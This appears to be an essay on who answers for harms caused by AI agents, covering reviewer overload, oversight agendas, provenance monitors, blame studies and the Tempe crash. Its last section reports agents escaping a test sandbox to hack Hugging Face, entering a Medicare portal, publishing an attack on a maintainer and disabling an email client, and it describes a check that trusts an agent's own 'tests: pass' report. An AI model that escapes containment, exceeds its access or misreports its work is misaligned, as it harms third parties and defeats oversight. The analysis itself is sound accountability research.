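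Romanchuk and Bondar say that a person has *authority* over a decision if the organisation gives them the formal right to make it. A person has *capacity* if, in the time available, they can work out what the decision does and how it might go wrong, well enough to be responsible for it. A decision $D$ falls into a responsibility vacuum if it takes effect and nobody has both:

$$\text{Occurred}(D) \;\wedge\; \forall E\;\neg\big(\text{Authority}(E,D) \wedge \text{Capacity}(E,D)\big)$$

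Here $E$ stands for anyone or anything that might be responsible. A responsibility vacuum can arise with a single overworked reviewer, whereas a responsibility void requires several agents to combine their actions.

Suppose agents produce 400 changes a day, and six reviewers each have six hours a day to check them. That allows 5.4 minutes for each change. If a typical change takes 30 minutes to understand, the reviewers can properly check 72 of the 400. Checking them all would require 34 reviewers.

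Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding more automated checks, as most companies would, makes the problem worse. Such checks can show that a program runs and passes its existing tests, but not that the tests are good enough or that the change does what anyone wanted. A reviewer with 5.4 minutes can see that checks have passed much faster than she can read the code, so each new check gives her another reason not to read it, and in time nobody expects her to. The company's records don't show this, because an approval looks the same whether or not the reviewer understood the change.

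Some of the ticks may also be poor evidence that the work was checked. In one of the paper's examples, a program accepts a change if the agent's report contains the words "tests: pass", without checking that anyone ran the tests. After a failure, the reviewer refers investigators to the automated checks, which relied on the agent's own report.

The paper offers an argument and no data. Its examples are schematic, and Romanchuk and Bondar say that the conclusion follows from their assumptions and needs no empirical test. They are right about their central claim, that enough changes will overwhelm any fixed number of reviewers, because it is simple arithmetic. But arithmetic can't establish how many companies have reached that point, or that automated checks do more harm than good. If a check reliably catches a common type of error, reviewers can stop looking for it and spend their few minutes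 on something else. It would take an experiment to find out whether they do that or just approve changes faster.

Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that beyond a certain workload, understanding stops playing any part in approval, rather than fading gradually. This assumes that reviewers spread their time evenly over all the changes. The six reviewers could instead pick the 72 riskiest changes, check them properly and admit that they had not checked the rest. They cannot do this if the company requires a signature on every change, so the signature rule causes much of the problem. It also puts a reviewer's name on failures she had little chance to prevent, and people may then blame her.

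The definition applies to one decision at a time, so it leaves out whoever decided that six people should approve 400 changes a day. That person had the authority to slow the agents down or hire more reviewers, and could have seen from simple arithmetic that the reviewers could not cope. In Jiang and Naumov's terms, this person is second-order responsible, which means they are responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the individual changes.

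The engineers in the delayed ambulance case had a month to examine each new version of the controller, but they could not judge it because they had no data from the app company. Workload therefore does not explain the delay. More time would have helped them only if they had used it to ask for the data.

### Answering for a batch or a whole system

Romanchuk and Bondar describe three ways to deal with the responsibility vacuum. A company can slow its agents down until reviewers can keep up, but it then loses much of the benefit of using them. It can let the system release changes on its own and accept liability as an organisation, which they admit abandons individual responsibility. Or it can make someone responsible for a batch of changes or a whole system, instead of for each change.

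The last option is the most promising, because a person can learn a lot about a batch without reading all of it. The agents produce 2,000 changes in a five-day week. Suppose 1% of them, or 20, contain a serious fault. The six reviewers can properly check 360 changes chosen at random. If they recognise every fault they see, they have about a 98% chance of finding at least one of the 20. On average they will miss 16, but the person in charge of the batch will almost certainly learn that something is wrong.

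Like Himmelreich's commander, she would then know how great the risk was, though not exactly where the harm would occur. If she released the batch anyway, she could be culpable for taking the risk. But this works only if she can also hold back a batch, slow the agents down and pay for the sample. Without these powers, the company has only moved the responsibility vacuum to someone more senior. Romanchuk and Bondar say little about these powers.

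Checking a sample also takes time, so if each change goes live as soon as an agent writes it, the reviewers may find a fault days after it has done damage. That may be acceptable if the company can undo the change. If it can't, for instance because the change sends out payments, the batch has to wait until the reviewers have checked the sample.

### Setting the rules in advance

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, also think that nobody can usefully approve an AI agent's actions one at a time. They imagine the leader of a research group who lets an agent manage her correspondence. It handles dozens of items an hour, and in one week it declines several meetings. Each refusal is sensible, since the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But students often ask at short notice, so they get more than their share of refusals. The leader cares about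 supervising her students and would object to this pattern, though not to any single refusal.

If she approved every message, the agent would save her no time, but if she only reviewed its work occasionally, she might notice the pattern too late. Baum and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, setting out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Software then has to keep the agent within this agenda. At intervals, she compares the agent's actions with the agenda and revises it. She may discover, for example, that she never wrote down that students come first.

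They describe four "constellations" of responsibility for when something goes wrong. The last column applies them to the city:

| Constellation | Who is responsible | Possible counterpart in the city |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda was reasonable and the person in charge followed it up, but harm occurred anyway | The person in charge must answer for the harm but is not to blame | An operator is on duty and the rules are sound, but the avenue fills too quickly |
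| The person in charge was careless in writing, checking or revising the agenda | The person in charge, who may be to blame | Nobody writes down that ambulances must get through, or compares this year's timings with last year's |
| The agenda was reasonable, but the technology did not carry it out | The provider of the technology | The city orders priority for ambulances, and the controller ignores it |
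| Several agents or several people in charge act together | Left open for later work | The controller and the app both send cars to the avenue |

In the first constellation, the person in charge is strictly answerable in Kiener's sense, which does not require fault. Baum and colleagues argue that she had an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm, when she wrote the agenda. This is their reply to the objection that nobody can answer for a harm they had no chance to foresee. She and the provider may both have to answer for the whole harm.

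This proposal makes the research leader responsible. She has a duty before the agent acts and knows it is hers, and those affected know whom to ask. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would say this closes a gap in active responsibility. But Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal can also produce nothing more than records, if an organisation writes agendas and files inspection reports that change nothing. They call this "oversight theatre" and say that a person who only goes through these motions has not met her duty. They also accept that the work takes time and attention, so oversight will not be effective if her employer allows her neither.

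The ambulance case lies mostly outside the theory. Baum and colleagues limit it to cases with a single person in charge, which excludes those where an institution, such as a city, is in charge. They also exclude cases where several parties act together, as the controller and the app did when they filled the avenue. The city could still have used the theory as a reason to put one named official in charge of the signals, including deciding who could override them.

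Rules set in advance suit fast systems because software can apply them without waiting for anyone. Romanchuk and Bondar mention that stock-market regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically, after trading became too fast for people to oversee. Irreversible actions are harder to deal with, because the agenda has to forbid them or require the research leader's approval before they first happen. She can correct a bias against students next week, but she cannot take back an unpublished manuscript that the agent has sent to the wrong person. If she did not anticipate such an action, she remains answerable for the harm, but her oversight has not prevented it.

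Baum and colleagues conclude from these limits that people should postpone using a high-risk agent if nobody can write, inspect and revise a workable agenda for it with current technology.

### Measuring each party's contribution

Inspections depend on good records, and Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that present records are too coarse. AI agents often use tools from several companies, and tools that each pass their own safety review may still do harm in combination. Hu and colleagues want systems to keep "explicit provenance", a running record that measures how much each component and the party behind it contributed to what happened. Investigators should be able to trace these contributions, and the record should be available early enough for someone to interrupt the system.

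They define the causal contribution of party $p$ to a harm $\omega$ as the difference that the party made to its probability:

$$\kappa(p,\omega,\tau) = \Pr[\omega \mid \tau] - \Pr[\omega \mid \tau_{-p}]$$

Here $\tau$ is the sequence of events that occurred, and $\tau_{-p}$ is the same sequence without $p$'s relevant decisions. Suppose the patient in the ambulance had a 90% chance of dying, but would have had a 20% chance if the manager had kept an operator. The manager's contribution is then 0.7. If her chance of dying would have been 30% with the app company's drivers spread over several roads, the company's contribution is 0.6.

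A party's share of responsibility is proportional to its contribution if a reasonably informed person in its position should have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Institutions such as regulators and standards bodies receive whatever is left, so the shares always add up to 1. The foreseeability test applies the usual knowledge condition and prevents a company from escaping responsibility by choosing not to find out about a risk.

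If both the manager and the app company should have foreseen the death, the formula sets their shares of responsibility in the ratio 7 to 6, but the definitions don't determine how much they bear in total. They could bear all of it, with shares of about 54% and 46%, or they could bear 35% and 30%, with the remaining 35% left for institutions.

A worse problem arises when either of two parties would have caused the harm alone. If Jiang and Naumov's factories A and B both dump their waste in the river, the fish would die even without A's waste, so A's contribution is zero. By the same reasoning, B's is too. All the responsibility then goes to institutions and none to the two polluters. Chockler and Halpern's measure handles this case much better because it gives each factory a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

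Hu and colleagues accept that nobody can observe $\kappa$ directly, but think engineers can estimate it. Their preliminary trials used four sets of test tasks for AI agents, including browsing websites and serving customers. A monitoring program read what an agent had done so far and estimated whether it was about to fail. The trained monitors did substantially better than chance and better than a general-purpose language model not trained for the job. On the browsing tasks, returning to the home page early was a strong sign of failure, with a risk score of 0.857, while a search closely related to the task scored 0.038.

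These trials show that a monitor can predict failure on a test task, but they do not measure who caused a real harm. An agent that keeps returning to the home page may be failing because of its language model, a badly designed website or an impossible task. Hu and colleagues nevertheless use one warning sign, a poorly chosen search, as evidence that the developer of a tool failed to set proper limits. Their own definition of a contribution requires comparing what happens with and without that developer's decisions, which the monitor had not done.

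Provenance mainly creates a record. Hu and colleagues link each component to the party that built or maintains it, so investigators would know whom to approach. They want every party to document its obligations before the system goes into use. They also say that people must judge what was foreseeable and how much weight to give each kind of responsibility.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes how accountability usually works in three phases: one person provides information, another questions them about it, and the questioner then reaches a judgement and may impose a sanction. A good record makes the information more reliable and the questioning better informed, but it cannot replace a person who answers the questions or another who has the power to make them answer. Whether the victims also receive compensation depends on the law of liability.

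A monitor can keep pace with a fast system, and it can help with irreversible actions if it warns while someone can still step in. It also needs a way to stop the system without waiting for a reviewer who has 400 other warnings to read. The trials measured how well the monitors recognised an approaching failure, not whether interrupting an agent prevented harm.

Gradual harm is harder to catch because no single step has to look like a failure. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and call for research into monitoring that follows many users over long periods. In the city, no ambulance had yet been late, so there were no past failures of the controller on which to train a monitor. A useful warning would have required tracking the number of operators as well as the traffic, and someone would first have had to realise that the number mattered.

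## Whom people blame when a machine does harm

A person assigned to oversee a machine may get the blame if it does harm. Danaher predicted that people would look for a culprit even when nobody deserved blame. Accident records, experiments and interviews give some idea of whom they blame.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, even though she had little control over the failure, and the technology keeps its reputation. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, though here a person protects the technology.

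One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where the operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error. The presidential commission also wrote that without human failures it would have been a minor incident. Yet the control room had no direct display of the water level in an important tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks even though one of its pipes kept clogging.

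Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring a computer. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. At very steep angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. CNN mentioned only late in its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and was already replacing the sensors.

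Elish thinks the rules for certifying autopilots encourage this kind of blame. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover itself causes an accident, no part of the machine has officially failed, so only the pilot is left to blame.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and by the time the accidents became public nearly two years later, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it properly.

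A few famous accidents, studied mostly through American press reports, cannot show how often this happens. The operators were also partly at fault, and Elish accepts that the Air France pilots had enough time and information to recover. Her argument is more convincing as a comparison between operators and the designers and managers who often had at least as much control but received much less blame.

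### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated the crash. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The software detected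 an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but then delayed braking for a second, because Uber was worried about false alarms and had built in the delay. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. A car at 45 mph travels about 100 metres in that time. She had spent a third of the drive looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB says she had put her phone. A television show was streaming on her account throughout the trip. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard.

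Several of Uber's decisions had made the car more dependent on Vasquez's attention:

- Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever it was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest.
- In the autumn of 2017, Uber reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars.
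- It filmed its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. In less than a year, the few checks it made had caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones.
- It had no safety division, and no manager whose only job was safety.

Uber therefore had both control and knowledge. After the crash, it put a second person back in each car and changed its radar frequencies so that the Volvo's braking could stay on, both of which it could have done earlier.

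### How the law treated the driver and the company

The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before, so the case went to another county for a decision on charges (Yavapai County Attorney, 2019). The Yavapai County Attorney wrote that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but gave no reasons, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted. But she recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019). By then, Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona (Fortune, 2019).

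*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, recounts that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge gave her three years' supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyer wanted Uber to share the blame because it had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez's only job was to watch the road.

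That answer assumes people can monitor an automated system and take over when it fails. Elish cites research showing that pilots become less aware as automation increases, and that people are bad at taking over at the last moment in an emergency. Google's designers had changed their approach to self-driving cars because they did not think they could solve this problem. Vasquez had already completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. If her mind had simply wandered on the next lap, she would fit Elish's description closely.

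Watching a television show is a different matter, since she could easily have avoided it and her employer forbade it. Her lawyers disputed that she was watching and said she was reading Uber's employee messaging program on her work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The streaming records fit both accounts. But she had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, and the tablet's data show that she was not.

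So Vasquez probably did deserve blame. But little of it reached Uber, which fits Elish's idea. The company paid a settlement and lost permission to test in Arizona, but it faced no criminal charge. Days after the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber was unlikely to be at fault but charges against the driver were possible. The NTSB later named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failures as contributing factors. The agency does not assign blame, but readers can easily take "probable cause" to mean fault.

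In the delayed ambulance case, the city had dismissed everyone who could have served as a crumple zone. If it had kept one operator, and he had been looking at his phone when the avenue filled up, he might well have faced charges, while the manager who dismissed the other two might not have.

### Who gets the blame in experiments

Real accidents differ in too many ways for anyone to tell which detail affected the blame, but experimenters can change one detail at a time. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies that did this with people from Britain and the United States. Participants read a short story in which hacked bank accounts led to financial losses, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each actor caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how far it could have foreseen the outcome. They rated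 each actor separately, so they could blame one more without blaming another less.

In Study 1, 50 people read that a user had asked an AI system to make money and that the system had chosen to hack bank accounts. Blame averaged 78 for the AI and 45 for the user. Participants disagreed more about the user's blame (standard deviation 35 points) than about the AI's (24 points).

Study 2 compared three versions of the story, each with more than 50 readers:

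| What happens | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 47 | 87 |
| The user asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decides by itself to seek power, and hacks to get money | 73 | 49 |

Most of the blame went to whoever chose the hacking. It made no significant difference whether the AI had also chosen the goal. The user in the last version had not asked for money but was still given an average blame rating of 49. Participants may have thought, like Himmelreich, that whoever sets such a system to work takes a risk with other people's property. Or they may just have been reluctant to clear anyone in the story. The ratings are consistent with both explanations.

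Study 3 reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. Combined with Study 2, it shows how much blame people and AI systems received for the same act:

| Act | Blame when a human did it | Blame when an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacking on orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asking only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Choosing to hack | 94 | 74 |

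The human received at least 20 points more every time. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse an order. If so, participants were applying something like the control condition. The two studies used different participants, with average ages of 38 and 45, but this probably doesn't explain such large gaps.

Study 4 added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the developer's tests revealed that the system could attack banks, and the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer similarly in both versions. They also considered it a major cause of the loss, although it was far removed from the hacking. Adding the developer lowered the ratings for the user, especially when the user had asked only for money, but barely changed those for the AI. Carro and Lagnado take this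 as a sign that people still hold developers responsible even when they see the AI as a main cause.

Study 5 split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user asked only for money, blame averaged 79 for the tool, 70 for the language model and 28 for the user. The user had received 50 for the same request when the AI was not split. If this result holds up, a company could reduce the blame its customers receive just by describing its product as several components.

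All five studies used fictional crimes and told participants exactly what each actor had done. After a real accident, the public rarely knows that much, and companies may dispute the facts it does know. None of the stories involved harm that built up over months, so the studies are only a rough guide to whom people would blame for the delayed ambulance.

### Conflicting results

Other experiments give mixed results on whether people blame machines more than humans. Carro and Lagnado mention that Mei and colleagues (2025) found people blaming self-driving vehicles more than the humans involved, and that Brailsford and colleagues (2025) found people assigning more responsibility to AI systems in everyday joint work. Qiao and colleagues (2025), by contrast, found similar blame for humans and AI in healthcare. Stuart and Kneer (2021) found that people blamed a robot less than they blamed a human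 or a company for the same farming decision. These experiments differ in subject and in what the machine did, so they do not support a general rule that people blame machines more or less than humans.

A 2026 conference abstract, *In the loop, out of sync*, tests more directly whether operators become crumple zones. Its two experiments, with 780 participants in total, used a scenario in which a hospital's AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, a nurse, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

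In the first experiment, the nurse had to approve the decision, could step in if necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Having any part in the decision made a very large difference to her rating, but it hardly mattered whether she had to approve it or could only step in. Ratings of the AI stayed about the same in all three cases. The public may therefore see little difference between these two kinds of oversight, even where lawmakers distinguish them carefully.

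The second experiment also varied whether the system met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions, which require that the system respond to the right reasons and that at least one person understand it. When the system failed these conditions, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but they did not blame the nurse any less. This supports Elish's argument, because a nurse who works with a badly designed system has less real control and should presumably get less blame. The increases in blame were modest, with the system's design accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board.

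### Workers who have to explain the machine's decisions

People at work may have to answer for a machine even when there has been no accident. Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI decision-support systems: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes the three roles they found for AI. As an assistant, the AI advises a professional, such as a doctor, who still decides. As a manager, it produces a schedule or an allocation, and staff must justify any departure from it. As an arbiter, it makes the decision itself, for example by refusing a loan, and an employee has to explain the refusal to the customer.

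Workers had the least authority relative to what they had to answer for when the AI was an arbiter. One finance worker said the system left staff uninformed. Staff needed reasons for its decisions that they could pass on to customers, and a way to enter circumstances missing from its data, such as a bankruptcy caused by a medical emergency. Without these, a loan officer is like Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's doctor who cannot explain her own diagnosis, except that the loan officer did not make the decision. A manager could easily overlook this accountability gap because the customer still has someone to ask.

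The interviews cannot show how common the problem is, because Lee, Mutlu and Lee chose contrasting cases. The AI's role also tended to go with the type of job, so their effects are hard to separate. The researchers did not interview customers, so their study shows who has to explain a refusal but not whom the customer blames for it. SmarterArticles also reports a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, in which Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić found workers defending AI decisions they had not made.

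Companies may create more such jobs while trying to be responsible. In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked 29 experts whether responsible governance would fail if it treated AI agents as autonomous decision-makers, and 72% agreed. The resulting article recommends naming a human who is accountable for every decision. If that person can't stop the agent and has no time to check its work, naming them only determines in advance who will be blamed.

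### What blaming the machine leaves open

Blame ratings record opinions, which can be wrong, so experiments can show whether people find someone to blame but not whether that person deserves it. High ratings fit both the view that someone is always responsible and Danaher's prediction that people will settle on a scapegoat. Deciding between the two requires separate evidence about what the blamed party knew and could control, such as the NTSB's findings on Vasquez and Uber.

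The ratings still matter in practice. Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causes often rest on common sense, so a jury may reason much like their participants. A rule that most people find arbitrary may also be hard to enforce.

People who blame an AI direct their anger at something that cannot answer for the harm. The machine cannot suffer punishment, as Sparrow argued, and it has no money of its own to compensate anyone. Participants who gave the AI a blame rating of 78 may have meant that it deserved blame as a person would, or only that the fault lay in the software. Only the first interpretation leaves a culpability gap, because the developer may still be to blame for a fault in the software.

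Blaming the machine does less damage if people also blame the humans behind it. The developer in Study 4 received high ratings alongside the AI, which is reassuring. But Joo (2024), cited by Carro and Lagnado, found that people who attribute a mind to an AI blame it more and hold the human less accountable. A company could then draw blame away from itself by making its product seem more like a person. To test this, researchers would have to ask participants who should apologise, pay compensation or lose their job, as well as whom they blame.

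## Who has answered for recent harms, and what the law provides

In four incidents in 2026, AI agents did things their owners had not asked for, and in each case we can check who came forward, who admitted fault and who paid.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards removed. The agents escaped a test environment that should have been isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn more about the test they were taking. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The damage seems to have been limited. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the agents had reached only five datasets belonging to customers.

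At first, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whose agents had broken into Hugging Face. The law professor Gabriel Weil recounts in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but did not identify the model behind them. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

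OpenAI admitted that its agents had carried out the attack and promised stronger safeguards, but this falls short of admitting fault. It described the attack as evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before that agents had escaped, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had disclosed 27 of these incidents, and IBTimes UK points out that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks.

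Both descriptions could be true. No human directed the agents to Hugging Face, but a company that knows its agents sometimes escape can foresee that they may damage someone else's computers, even if it cannot predict whose. If California proves its allegations, the company will resemble Himmelreich's commander, who knowingly creates a risk, much more than Matthias's blameless manufacturer.

Nobody has yet paid a penalty. Weil wrote in July that Hugging Face did not seem inclined to sue. A public-interest law group sued OpenAI in September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court order to prevent further attacks, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California has also sued, asking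 that OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*). No court had ruled on California's claims when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* described them in November.

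The state is asking for civil penalties of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two named OpenAI companies would owe at most $400,000 between them, which is trivial for a business of that size. The court could instead count one violation for every customer misled by a false safety claim, which would make the total far higher.

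### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website in June, while researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from one health agency, then enters the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, and retrieves public and non-public data. |
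| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team finds the incident while reviewing billions of past runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, that is meant for tip-offs from the public. |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email in a daily check of the inbox. |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal had a weakness. |

The prime minister's office did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company later apologised and set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

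The apology has so far been the main consequence for the company. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The same article says the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI will probably face no penalty.

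In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One is to consider requiring that AI safety incidents be reported within a fixed time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. It has not published the review's findings, so the public does not know who the reviewers thought was at fault.

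OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency about the break-in, though it had no legal duty to report it. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion. Australia learned who was behind the break-in only because OpenAI looked for it and chose to report it.

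### An anonymous owner and a disabled mailbox

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting program Matplotlib, rejected code because an AI agent had submitted it. The agent then published a blog post attacking his character and motives. Its owner later came forward anonymously and said they had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand. They also shared the agent's instructions, which told it to have strong opinions and not to back down.

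Someone who gives an agent such instructions, lets it publish anything and seldom checks on it can foresee that it may insult people. The owner therefore seems to deserve some blame, even if they did not foresee this particular post. But Shambaugh could not demand an apology from the owner or sue them for defamation without knowing who they were.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which everyone involved was known. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make a group of AI agents misbehave. Each agent had an owner, who controlled its settings. Someone other than the owner asked one agent to protect a secret in an email. The agent had no tool for deleting the email, so it disabled its entire email client without properly checking whether the secret was gone.

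Several parties contributed to this. The researcher made the request, the owner ran the agent that acted on it, and the experiment's designers gave the agents very broad powers over their machines. The company that trained the underlying model also shaped how the agent responded. Shapira and colleagues judge that their agents could carry out parts of a task but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it back to a person. An owner who knows this and still lets strangers give the agent orders is taking an obvious risk. In this case, the experiment was meant to explore that risk, everyone had agreed to it, and nobody had a complaint.

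### Nobody responsible and nobody found

| Incident | Who could be identified | What they admitted | Who paid or faced a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI, five days after the victim's announcement | That its agents did it | Nobody yet, though two lawsuits have begun |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, 83 days after the break-in | That its agent did it, with an apology | Nobody |
| Matplotlib | Nobody by name | The owner admitted running the agent but denied ordering the post | Nobody |
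| Disabled mailbox | Everyone | The researchers published the incident themselves | Nobody, and nobody had reason to |

None of the four incidents is a clear example of a responsibility gap, though the last column might suggest one. In the Matplotlib case, somebody is probably to blame but the victim can't find out who, as in Lauwaert and Oimann's example of a man who steps in chewing gum. In the Medicare case, the company has identified itself, but neither the police nor a regulator has acted against it. Whether OpenAI was culpable for the Hugging Face incident depends on what it knew in July, which a court can examine.

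Identifying who owns a harmful agent still depends heavily on luck and goodwill. An attack in May on RubyGems, a public software library, remained unexplained until independent researchers traced it to OpenAI agents, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). They traced it partly because some of the hostile packages had "oai" in their names, a clue that a more careful owner would not have left. OpenAI said it was investigating.

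### Negligence and employers' liability

Once a victim knows whom to sue, the usual claim is negligence. Keith (2026) explains in *Panel*, a report on a discussion in Washington, that the victim generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused an injury that the law recognises. The claim is about the company's conduct, so it makes no difference whether the AI is an agent in any deeper sense. A former Federal Trade Commission official told the audience that lawyers are not pursuing the model itself.

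American judges sometimes judge precautions by a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is careless if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm without it, and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose that keeping one operator costs the city in the ambulance case $80,000 a year, and that a death counts as a loss of $10 million. If the yearly chance of a fatal delay without the operator is 1 in 200, the expected loss is $50,000, and dismissing him is not careless. If the growing traffic on the avenue raises the chance to 1 in 50, the expected loss is $200,000, and dismissing him is. A staffing cut that was reasonable when the controller arrived may therefore be negligent a year later. The manager would have had to notice that $P$ had changed, and the monthly figures did not show it.

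A victim of a powerful AI system faces a similar problem with evidence. Weil doubts that Hugging Face could easily prove negligence, because there is no settled view of what counts as reasonable care in testing such models, and the developer holds most of the relevant documents. He wrote this before California made its allegations about earlier escapes. If true, those allegations would strengthen a negligence claim.

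If a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, the company would have been liable, just as the bakery was liable for its driver's carelessness. But an AI agent is not an employee and has no legal duties to break, so it commits no legal wrong for which the company could be held liable.

Legislators could change this, but Weil shows that the result would be odd, because the rule would protect developers in the cases where they had lost the most control. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who handles a customer too roughly, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Similarly, a developer would be liable when its agent used unlawful means to complete the assigned task, as at Hugging Face, but probably not when the agent pursued a goal it had picked up in training.

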